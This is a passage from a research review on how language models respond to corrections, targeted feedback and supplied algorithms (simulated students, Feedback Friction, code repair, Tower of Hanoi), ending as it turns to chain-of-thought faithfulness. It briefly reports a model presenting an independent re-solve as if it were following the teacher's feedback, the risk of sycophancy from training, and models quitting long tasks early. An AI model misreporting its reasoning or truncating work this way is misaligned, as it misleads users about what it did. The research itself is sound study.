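A student who always switched after targeted feedback and never otherwise would score 1. One who switched equally often after all three would score 0. These are some of the results on the MalruleLib questions with the basic prompt:

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
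| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 80B, thinking version | 96% | 95% | 95% | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

No model scored above 0.14 on either set of questions, even when the prompt told it to consider whether the feedback connected to its approach. The Llama scores flatter the models, too. The formula can be rewritten as

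$$\text{SFS} = (F_{\text{targeted}} - F_{\text{misaligned}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(F_{\text{misaligned}} - F_{\text{generic}})$$

The first term shows whether the model responds differently to feedback about its own misconception than to feedback about another. For Llama 3.3 70B, that term is 0.02. The other 0.08 of its score comes from switching more often after detailed feedback than after a bare "wrong", whether or not the detail was relevant.

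One problem was to solve |x + 1| = −14. The equation has no solution because an absolute value can't be negative, but the student answered 13. The misaligned feedback only pointed out that the bars enclose the whole expression x + 1. The thinking version of Qwen3 80B replied that it had forgotten that absolute values are never negative, and concluded that the equation had no solution. The feedback had mentioned neither point. The model had apparently solved the problem again and presented the result as a response to the teacher.

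Do and colleagues call this sycophantic problem solving, but sycophancy usually means agreeing with people to please them. Their classification of the replies found that models rarely gave in without engaging with the feedback and mostly gave a proper correction. Models that were better at solving the problem after being told only "wrong" tended to score lower.

### What the low scores mean

These scores aren't contradiction rates, because the prompt gave only the wrong answer and never stated the misconception behind it. A wrong answer often has several possible causes, and we can hardly expect a model to wait for feedback on a particular misconception if the prompt doesn't identify it. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models (2026)* argues that a valid simulation has to specify what the simulated learner can and cannot access. Do and colleagues' basic prompt specifies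 almost none of this. A fairer test would describe the misconception, as Yeltekin and Bauer do, and then give the three kinds of feedback.

A second version of the experiment came closer to this. The model had to explain its wrong answer in one sentence before it received the feedback. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, found that several of the stronger models gave coherent explanations that matched the intended misconception, but the scores stayed low. After irrelevant feedback, the model abandoned a misconception it had stated in its own words. This is better evidence than the main result that models fail to follow a stated misconception.

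The standard for a faithful student is also debatable. Some real pupils who hear that an answer is wrong will check their work and find the mistake, particularly if it was a slip. The study has no real pupils for comparison, so it doesn't show how often a realistic student would switch after generic feedback. A rate of 93% is hard to believe, but 0%, the rate that scores best, seems equally unlikely.

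### Training a simulated student to hold on

Do and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the smaller models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, to be more selective about when to correct an answer. They used example replies, written by GPT-4o-mini, in which the student corrects the answer after targeted feedback but otherwise defends it, keeps it or becomes confused. Qwen's score rose by 0.555 on the MalruleLib questions and 0.250 on Eedi's, while Llama's rose by 0.447 on MalruleLib and 0.090 on Eedi.

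Next they used reinforcement learning, with the same kind of group comparison as DeepSeek-R1 but four attempts per prompt. After targeted feedback, a reply earned 1 for switching to the correct answer and −1 for anything else. After the other two kinds it earned −0.5 for switching and 0.5 for not switching. If all three kinds are equally common, the average reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2F_{\text{targeted}} - 1) + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - F_{\text{misaligned}}\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - F_{\text{generic}}\right) = \tfrac{2}{3}\,\text{SFS}$$

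so training on the reward directly raises the score. In three of the four combinations of model and question set, this stage made the model switch more often after targeted feedback without making it switch more often after misaligned feedback. Llama on the Eedi questions was the exception, as it began to switch more after both. Preference training, the method behind LookAlike, added little to the fine-tuning.

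Some of the improvement may have come from a shortcut. The generic feedback is always the same message, so a model can learn to keep its answer whenever that message appears. If Qwen3 4B had learned only this, its score on the MalruleLib questions would have risen by about 0.47. Fine-tuning raised it by more, so the model must have learned something about the other feedback as well. On the Eedi questions, the score rose by only about half of what the shortcut alone would give, even though Do and colleagues report that the models' response to generic feedback was close to ideal after fine-tuning. For both to be true, Qwen3 4B must have become noticeably less willing to accept feedback that did address its misconception.

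Models trained on one set of questions also improved substantially on the other. Do and colleagues take this as a sign of a general ability to tell relevant from irrelevant feedback. But the same generic message appears in both sets, so the shortcut would carry over too. Separate results for targeted and misaligned feedback on the unfamiliar questions would be more convincing than the combined score.

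## Correct feedback on a wrong answer

The simulated students that Do and colleagues studied gave up their wrong answers after almost any remark from a teacher. Models can be much harder to correct when the wrong answer is their own. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question, with an explanation of the error after every failed attempt. Accuracy levelled off below what the researchers thought the feedback should have allowed.

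Correct feedback on a wrong answer implies at least that the answer should change. It often doesn't imply what the new answer should be, because researchers leave the correct answer out so that the model can't copy it. Repeating the rejected answer therefore contradicts the feedback, but a model that gives a new wrong answer may have followed the feedback and then made another mistake.

### Ten attempts with the answer hidden

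In the experiment, a model called the solver answers a question and a program checks the answer. If it is wrong, a second model writes feedback. This model receives the correct answer, all the earlier attempts and, for some datasets, a full worked solution. It is instructed to explain which step went wrong or how to reach the answer, without revealing the answer itself. The solver then tries again with the whole history in its prompt. The loop stops at a correct answer or after ten attempts, so accuracy cannot fall from one attempt to the next.

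The feedback had three grades. The lowest was only a notice that the answer was wrong. The middle grade was an explanation that the solver model itself wrote after seeing the correct answer, and the highest was one that GPT-4.1 mini wrote. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, but only the Llama models received all three grades.

A filter replaced the correct answer with "[masked]" wherever it appeared in the feedback. It matched every way of writing the correct letter on multiple-choice questions and every accepted form of the answer on trivia questions. In ordinary five-digit multiplication, it also masked the partial products, because a solver given those would only need to add them.

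Jiang and colleagues compared the results with a target accuracy, which is what an ideal model would reach by using all the feedback. They give no formula, but they link the target to labels on the problems that stayed unsolved. The most natural reading is that every failure counts against the model unless bad feedback or a flaw in the question explains it. If *A* is accuracy after the last attempt and *r* is the share of the remaining failures labelled as resistance to feedback, then

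$$\text{target} = A + r(1 - A)$$

A model that solves 80% of the problems and resists feedback on three quarters of the rest would have a target of 95%. On this reading, the gap between accuracy and target depends entirely on how reliable the labels are.

### Where accuracy levelled off

With GPT-4.1 mini's feedback, accuracy rose quickly for two to four attempts and then more slowly. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the best models finished 15 to 25 percentage points below target, or about five to seven problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the gap was 3 to 8 points.

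With explanations in the feedback, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA. When it was told only that its answer was wrong, it reached 46.7% and 85.9%, so the explanations helped a lot.

The 85.9% is surprisingly low, because a program that tried the four options in turn would get every question right by its fourth attempt, and Maverick had ten. The reported percentages fit the 198-question version of GPQA, which would mean that Maverick failed on 28 questions. Each question has only three wrong options, so at least seven of Maverick's ten answers to each of the 28 must have been unreadable or repeats of an option the feedback had already ruled out. Jiang and colleagues noticed the same repetition in other multiple-choice tests, where models often stayed with one or two options throughout. These repeats are the clearest contradictions in the study. GPT-4.1 mini's explanations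 reduced the 28 failures to seven.

The worst results came from multiplication in base 16. The models had to read ordinary-looking numbers in base 16, where 15 × 4 is 54 because 15 means 21 and 54 means 84. No model scored above 20%, although the filter hid only the final sum and left the partial products visible. Both Claude models came close to 100% on ordinary five-digit multiplication, even with the partial products hidden. The familiar meaning of the digits may have interfered with the stated rule, as the familiar meaning of the plus sign did for Llama in the experiments with swapped operators. Some of the feedback was also wrong, because GPT-4.1 mini had trouble with base 16 too. This lowered the target, but the models still fell short of it.

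### How much comes from trying again

Part of the improvement would have happened without any explanation. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, measured this part with 13 open-weight models of 1 to 120 billion parameters, each of which served as both student and teacher. This table shows how many percentage points the students gained between their first and tenth attempts:

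| Task | No feedback | Feedback from the same model | Feedback from the best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Competitive programming | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Language puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retrying alone produced roughly half the gain students made with the best teacher. The true share may be higher, because Cupiał and colleagues picked each student's best teacher after seeing the results.

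The choice of student, the model receiving the feedback, explained 77% to 97% of the variation in gains, and the choice of teacher explained 1% to 12%. This fits the view that the student is the main bottleneck. But a student's gain also depends on whether it can solve the problem at all, so the figures don't isolate whether or how well it uses feedback.

Feedback quality can still matter a great deal. Most of these teachers didn't see the correct answer. When Cupiał and colleagues showed it to Gemma 4 teachers, the final accuracy of those teachers' students on the language puzzles rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. The effect on the other tasks was much smaller.

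### What counts as resistance

Jiang and colleagues sorted the problems that the Claude models hadn't solved after ten attempts by the apparent reason for the failure:

| Questions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Resistance | Poor feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Standard | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| MMLU Pro | Extended thinking | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
| GPQA | Standard | 100% | 0% | 0% |
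| GPQA | Extended thinking | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | Standard | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA | Extended thinking | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | Standard | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | Extended thinking | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages leave out every problem that the model solved along the way, so they don't show that models resist most of the feedback they get. In some rows, very few problems remained. The GPQA figures for extended thinking are six sevenths and one seventh, so they probably describe seven or 14 problems. If there were seven, the model resisted feedback on six of 198 questions, or 3%. The MMLU Pro figures for extended thinking fit 78 problems, which is a more useful sample size.

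OpenAI's o4-mini assigned the labels after reading the first five rounds of each dialogue. Two people also labelled samples of 50 errors per task, or presumably all the errors where fewer remained. o4-mini agreed with them 96% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1 mini. But high raw agreement is easy to achieve when one label dominates. On AIME, for example, a judge that always answered "resistance" would have produced the same results as o4-mini.

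The example of resistance that Jiang and colleagues print is also debatable. The question asks which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, and Llama-4-Scout answered wheat, citing the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. The feedback was to consider the crop that had really triggered the revolution, not a widely known one associated with it later. It didn't identify wheat as the error or include any fact that would point to another crop. Scout chose wheat again, which does contradict the feedback, but o4-mini was instructed to attribute the failure to the feedback when it was too vague to help, and this feedback arguably was.

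The label may also cover problems that were too hard. A model can correct a wrong step and then fail at a later one. o4-mini could have classified a problem as too complicated for the model, but apparently never did so for AIME.

### Causes that didn't fit

Jiang and colleagues tested several possible causes and found support for none of them. One was overconfidence. They measured confidence in the first answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities,

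$$\text{confidence} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t\right)$$

so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a confidence of 0.6. On most of the datasets, more confident first answers were more often correct. Confidence did not reliably predict how much a model improved with feedback.

Another possible explanation was that models favor their existing knowledge of familiar subjects over the feedback. For one set of trivia questions, the researchers measured familiarity by Wikipedia page views and found no consistent relationship with Llama 3.3's accuracy. To test whether longer reasoning was the problem, they compared five-digit with six-digit multiplication, and Llama-4-Scout improved more on the six-digit problems. These tests cover few models and tasks, so they weaken the three explanations without ruling them out.

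The Llama models also failed on different questions. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one model failed to solve, all three failed on only two. This suggests that resistance to feedback isn't a fixed property of certain questions, although the overlap would have to be small if one model failed on only a few.

Jiang and colleagues don't report a test of whether the solver was copying its earlier answers, all of which were in its prompt. Having text in the prompt tends to make a model more likely to write it again. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured this effect in six small models that issue commands to software tools. After a failed command and its error message entered the transcript, the models wrote exactly the same command on 19% of items, up from 0%. Most of the effect came from the presence of the command, and very little from the meaning of the error message.

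Larger models may be less prone to this copying. In the experiments with Gemma 4, showing five earlier rounds instead of one improved average results in mathematics and programming. If copying were the main problem, the longer history should have made the results worse.

### Rejecting repeated answers

To keep models from repeating themselves, Jiang and colleagues made their output more random. They started the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, at 0 and raised it by 0.15 with each attempt. The answers became more varied but barely more accurate.

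Filtering out repeated answers worked better. For each new attempt, the solver wrote 25 answers, and a program discarded any the solver had already tried. The program then picked one of the remaining answers at random, or any of the 25 if none remained. Llama-4-Scout and Llama-4-Maverick improved on both multiple-choice and other questions but still fell short of their targets.

This remedy uses only the fact that the old answer is wrong, so it would work equally well if the feedback contained no explanation. On a four-option question, it should lead to the correct answer by the fourth attempt as long as each batch contains a new option. If such a question was still unsolved after ten attempts, all 25 answers in several of the batches must have been unreadable or already rejected.

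Training is a more direct approach. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) first found that Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 also left many hard problems unsolved after several rounds with a teacher who knew the answer. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to describe how the solution of an equation behaves far from the origin. The teacher told it that its mistake was probably assuming that the solution was small. The model considered this, decided to keep its answer and repeated it exactly. After another hint, it gave the same answer again without any reasoning.

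The researchers then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematical dialogues with such a teacher and rewarded it for eventually reaching the correct answer. The trained model also did better with feedback in other fields. Its accuracy rose from 42% to 56% on language puzzles, from 33% to 37% in competitive programming and from 20% to 24% on grid puzzles. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts left all three almost unchanged, which is some evidence that the usual training doesn't teach models to use corrections. Klissarov and colleagues say their method could encourage sycophancy. The risk seems real, since training only with well-informed teachers gives a model little incentive to question corrections.

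### Revising a response after a user's complaint

Models do much better when the feedback is about a specific flaw that they can fix without solving a hard problem. In *RefineBench* (2025), a test with 1,000 problems from 11 fields, most models improved markedly with targeted feedback but very little when they revised their work on their own.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured the benefit of feedback by planting errors in good responses to 500 difficult requests. In one example, a database command to delete inactive users became one to delete all users. A model then revised each flawed response once, with or without simulated user feedback. The researchers also collected 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had models revise the responses users had complained about. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision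 had resolved the issue.

| Model | Issues | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | Planted | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real complaints | 26% | 53% |

The 95.6% includes many errors that Gemini would have fixed without feedback, which is partly why it looks so different from the results on AIME. Without feedback, Gemini missed about 274 of the 2,000 planted errors. It fixed 205 of these (75%) once it had the feedback. The corresponding figure is 72% for real complaints and only 37% for Qwen3-8B. So even on these easier tasks, Gemini failed to act successfully on about a quarter of the feedback it needed.

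Gemini 3 Flash also had an advantage on the planted errors, because it had planted them and written the feedback. The figures for real complaints are less certain because the judge agreed less with human annotators on them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 on planted errors and 0.24 on real complaints.

The judge was even less reliable at choosing the better of two revisions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases in which Gemini resolved the issue with feedback but not without it. The judge preferred the revision made with feedback in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases with real complaints. Researchers who relied on such preferences could easily conclude that feedback was useless when it had helped the model fix the problem.

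### Corrections to a program

Code repair allows a more direct test, because a correction can name the exact mistake and the new code shows how the model responded. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran four open-weight reasoning models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems. The models submitted incorrect patches in 188 of the 400 runs. One of two authors examined each incorrect patch, identified the defect, and searched the chain of thought for false statements that had led to it. They found 182 such statements.

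In one task, the model had to reserve certain tags on a forum for privileged users. It guessed that the check for reserved tags should be case-sensitive. But the forum software converts every tag to lower case, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED".

The researchers replayed each run to just before submission, sent the model a message correcting one false statement, and asked it to revise the patch. They then checked whether the new patch fixed the defect linked to that statement, even if the fix differed from their own.

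| Model | Corrections | Defect fixed | Whole task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61 | 47 (77.0%) | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47 | 41 (87.2%) | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34 | 34 (100%) | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40 | 40 (100%) | 3 |
| All four | 182 | 162 (89.0%) | 21 |

In about half of the 20 misses, the model left the faulty code as it was, and DeepSeek-V3.2 resubmitted its patch unchanged three times. In the others, the model tried to apply the correction but got it wrong. For example, Qwen3.6 was told that an object's method was called `dict()`, not `to_dict()`. It replaced the call with `dict(obj)`, a different operation that is also wrong.

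Only 11.5% of the corrections led to a solved task. Many patches had other defects, and in some cases the tests didn't check the behavior that the model had fixed. If Wang and colleagues had judged only by final test results, they would have missed most of the corrections the models followed. *Feedback Friction* checks only whether the final answer is correct, so it may likewise understate how often models use feedback. The code corrections were also easier to follow, because nobody had to hide the solution from the model.

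The 89% may be a little too high because the author who had found the false statement also judged whether the new patch fixed the defect. There were also no replays in which the model was only asked to check its work, so it's unclear how many of the defects it would have found unaided.

*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) includes a better control. The method compares passing and failing runs of a program to find the cause of a bug, then adds this diagnosis to the bug report. With the diagnoses, five repair systems solved significantly more of 300 issues. The gain disappeared when the diagnosis came from a different issue, so the systems must have been using the content of the diagnoses.

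A correct explanation seems to have much less influence when the prompt also contains a wrong plan. *Poison Valleys* (Skarich, 2026) gave models an explanation of a bug and a plan for repairing it, and varied which of the two was correct. In one task, a program claims several items from a queue and has to release them all if anything fails. One of the eleven wrong ideas Skarich devised for this task was to mark each item as available again after a failure. This is inadequate because other programs can see the items as claimed in the meantime.

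| Explanation | Plan | Queue task failed | Route-finding task failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 21.9% | 53.4% |
| Correct | Wrong | 54.7% | 83.0% |

After Skarich gave both conditions the same mix of models and errors, a wrong plan still raised failures by 32 points on the queue task and 29 on the route-finding task. The models had to contradict either the plan or the explanation, and the plan was closer to the code they had to write. When the plan was wrong, replacing a wrong explanation with a correct one reduced failures by only 6 points on the queue task and 2 on the route-finding task, and the 2-point difference could be chance. Skarich built both tasks for the experiment. He or she didn't measure how often the models adopted the supplied plan, so some failed tests may reflect unrelated mistakes.

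## A supplied algorithm carried out over many steps

A correction usually leaves the model to work out the new answer. If the prompt contains a complete algorithm, the model only has to carry it out, so a wrong result points to poor execution rather than a failure to find the method. Researchers often use the Tower of Hanoi for this test. The puzzle has three pegs, with discs stacked on the first peg and the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, moving one top disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

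To move *n* discs, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves, then

$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \quad M(1) = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad M(n) = 2^n - 1$$

Three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. No single move is hard, but one illegal move spoils the solution.

### Accuracy with and without the algorithm

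Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on this puzzle and three others. The models had to write out every move without tools, and a simulator checked the moves. Claude and DeepSeek could use up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers collected 25 responses per model at each puzzle size. Claude was nearly perfect with five discs, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs and soon fell to about zero.

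The researchers then gave the models pseudocode for the recursive solution in the prompt. Accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of discs. The researchers had expected carrying out an algorithm to take much less computation than devising one. They concluded that the models were limited in following logical steps as well as in finding solutions.

The models may also have failed to improve because they had already learned the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues print a chain of thought in which Claude writes out the recursive solution to a two-disc puzzle from memory. Pseudocode would add little for such a model. Its failures would still be errors of execution, but they wouldn't show that it had ignored the prompt.

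To answer this objection, the researchers repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue pieces on a line must swap sides. The pseudocode didn't help there either. But it describes a backtracking search, which tries possible moves and returns from dead ends, so the model still has to find the right moves. Only the Tower of Hanoi test separates executing an algorithm from searching for a solution.

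Even the Tower of Hanoi prompt tells the model only that it "can use this algorithm as a scratchpad", and the simulator accepts any sequence of legal moves that solves the puzzle. The experiment therefore measures whether models solve the puzzle when given the algorithm, which isn't quite the same as measuring whether they follow it.

### Which objections affect this result

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the collapse came mainly from the design of the experiments. One objection was that long solutions run into output limits. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or perhaps 13 discs. Models also sometimes stop early, and one wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".

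This objection applies to the test with the supplied algorithm, because the list of moves is just as long. But it can't explain most of the collapse. An eight-disc solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the theoretical limit. In Shojaee and colleagues' data, the first error on eight discs typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the puzzle with a budget of 30,000 tokens and found no truncated responses.

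Lawsen also pointed out that some instances of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. The criticism is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues later restricted their analysis to smaller instances. However, they didn't use River Crossing to test supplied algorithms.

Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disc puzzle. In a few trials, the models were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Listing all 32,767 moves would have exceeded the original token budget. The result shows that the models could express the algorithm, which strengthens the case that their earlier failures were in executing it. It doesn't show that they could execute it themselves, because a computer runs the program. When the prompt already contains pseudocode, writing the program mostly means translating it.

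### How errors compound

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never recovers from an error, its chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. The number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of success falls to about 50% after 69 steps. The same arithmetic for the Tower of Hanoi gives:

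| Discs | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move | Accuracy per move for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 97.8% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 99.73% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 99.93% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About 0% | About 0% | 99.99993% |

A model can therefore be very reliable at single moves and still almost never solve a large puzzle. But a constant error rate doesn't fit Claude's results well. If "nearly perfect" with five discs means solving 95% of puzzles, the error rate per move would be about 0.17%, and Claude should solve about 66% of eight-disc puzzles. It should make an error in the first 50 moves only about 8% of the time, but with eight discs its first error typically came within those moves. With 12 discs it failed before move 50, although it got past move 100 with ten.

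So the error rate must have risen with the size of the puzzle, even near the start of the list. The models may have changed their method. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles the models tend to go straight to the list of moves without working through the intermediate positions. Shojaee and colleagues found that the reasoning became shorter as the puzzles approached the point where accuracy collapsed. A model that stops tracking the discs has partly abandoned the procedure, so its errors are more than occasional slips.

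### Supplying the plan and the knowledge

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a simpler test of execution in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the total after those two words is −18. The model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so it only has to carry out the steps.

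Sinha and colleagues gave Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models one word per turn and asked for the new total without written reasoning. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce this, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first turn. Accuracy per turn did fall as the task went on.

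To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. With an entirely correct history, the largest models they tested this way, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100. As the share of errors rose, the models' accuracy at that turn fell. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn didn't count as a new error. Earlier errors therefore made new ones more likely, much as a failed command in the transcript made small models more likely to write it again.

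Larger models still showed this effect, but not Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, whose accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors had no influence. Reinforcement learning may also have made the models less likely to continue an existing pattern.

The researchers also gave models many words at once and measured how many they could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could sum no more than six. Reasoning models did far better. The last column, which isn't from the study, shows the error rate that would produce each result if errors were independent.

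| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

A model with GPT-5's implied error rate would solve the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi about 90% of the time. GPT-5 itself might not, because a model can add numbers in any order and in separate groups, while each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the position left by earlier moves.

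### Slips and disregarded procedures

A model that makes one illegal move in 1,023 has carried out more than 99.9% of the algorithm correctly. Its output still contradicts the algorithm, so a researcher who scores only the list as a whole gives it a zero, the same score as a model that disregarded the algorithm and wrote random moves.

A model that disregards the supplied algorithm should fail even on short tasks, and its wrong result will often be the one a different procedure would produce. Compounding slips are not a good explanation for Llama's failures on short programs in which the plus sign meant subtraction, or for failures to apply a one-line rule in poker, because those tasks had too few steps. If a model is following the algorithm but slipping, the slips should be rare at each step and differ from one attempt to the next.

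Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that models fail at long procedures because small errors accumulate. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first *c* moves of a ten-disc puzzle. The prompt gave a rule that used each move's number in binary to determine which disc to move. They also shuffled the disc labels so that the models couldn't recite a memorized solution. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew, even though the number of discs stayed the same.

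Independent errors didn't fit the results well. In the researchers' model, small errors in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one, build up until a wrong token wins. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

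If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100% at 20 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. If errors were independent and accuracy at 100 moves were also 63%, it would be 91% at 20 moves and 40% at 200. The formula therefore predicts that accuracy stays near 100% for many moves and then falls steeply, which can look like a sudden loss of reasoning ability.

The good fit is only indirect evidence of the mechanism, because a different assumption about how the noise grows fits about equally well. Ordinary addition provides better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was erratic and didn't fit the formula, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt required a particular algorithm, its accuracy did fit. This suggests that the model was following the supplied algorithm, but imperfectly.

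Some errors are too consistent to be random. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the optimal strategy for each puzzle and asked for both the move and the resulting position. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were mostly wrong moves. In Checker Jumping, it usually chose the right move but wrote the new position incorrectly, often leaving one piece out of a long row of the same color. GPT-5.2 tended to add a piece.

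These errors clustered at particular steps, which differed between models. On large boards, both models failed at least half the time at a few positions and almost never at most others. In a puzzle with 15 pieces per side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started from that position and every time when it started two steps earlier, so it could evidently apply the rule for that step. The likely problem was copying a long row of identical symbols, rather than random slips or a failure to use the procedure.

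### Results from 2026

Open-weight models without tools, at least, still lose accuracy when they carry out long procedures in a single response. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 such models procedures of 5 to 95 arithmetic steps, each adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two earlier values. Average accuracy fell from 63% with five steps to 20% with 95. Kimi-K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b each lost more than 55 percentage points. Accuracy also fell when steps used values from further back.

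Some failed responses contained fewer numbered steps than the procedure. The model may have abandoned the procedure partway, or it may have combined two steps under one number without skipping either. The arithmetic can also get harder as the steps continue. If each step multiplies the two latest values, starting with 2 and 3, the seventh value is already 209,952. The tests also include infinities and division by zero. The fall to 20% therefore reflects harder steps as well as more of them.

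Models can carry out much longer procedures when a program divides the work for them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi without a single wrong move. Their program asked for one move per call and passed the resulting position to the next call. For each move, it kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If there is only one competing wrong answer and each vote is correct with probability *p*, the right answer wins with probability

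$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If each vote is 99% accurate, requiring a three-vote lead for each move gives about a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Requiring a four-vote lead raises that chance to about 99%. Relatively small models without reasoning training were good enough. The method works because the program keeps track of the position and repeats the procedure, so each model call only has to make one move.

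Voting fails when a model makes the same error in most of its attempts, as in Checker Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé therefore had the models predict eight steps ahead whenever the votes disagreed, and combined predictions that started from different positions. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved puzzles with 17 pieces per side, which take 323 moves, in 80% of runs. o4-mini solved puzzles with 13 per side in 76% of runs, whereas working one step at a time failed beyond 11 per side. Both models used low reasoning effort, so these figures probably understate what the strongest models can now do.

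A puzzle like the Tower of Hanoi is not much of a test for a model that can run code. Raju and Netrapalli note that models can easily write programs for such tasks, and the computer then carries out the steps. Tools help less when the model itself has to decide what to do at each step. In *AgentFloor* (2026), GPT-5 passed only 10% of tasks that required it to respect a set of constraints over 8 to 12 tool calls. But those tasks also required planning, so the low score doesn't show how well GPT-5 would follow a complete procedure with tools.

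## Chains of thought that researchers have altered

Besides testing whether a model follows an algorithm supplied in the prompt, researchers can test whether its answer follows from its own reasoning. They stop the model partway through its chain of thought, alter the text, let it continue and see whether the answer changes.

### Cutting chains short and planting mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the main versions of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model usually wrote three to six sentences of reasoning before it chose an option.

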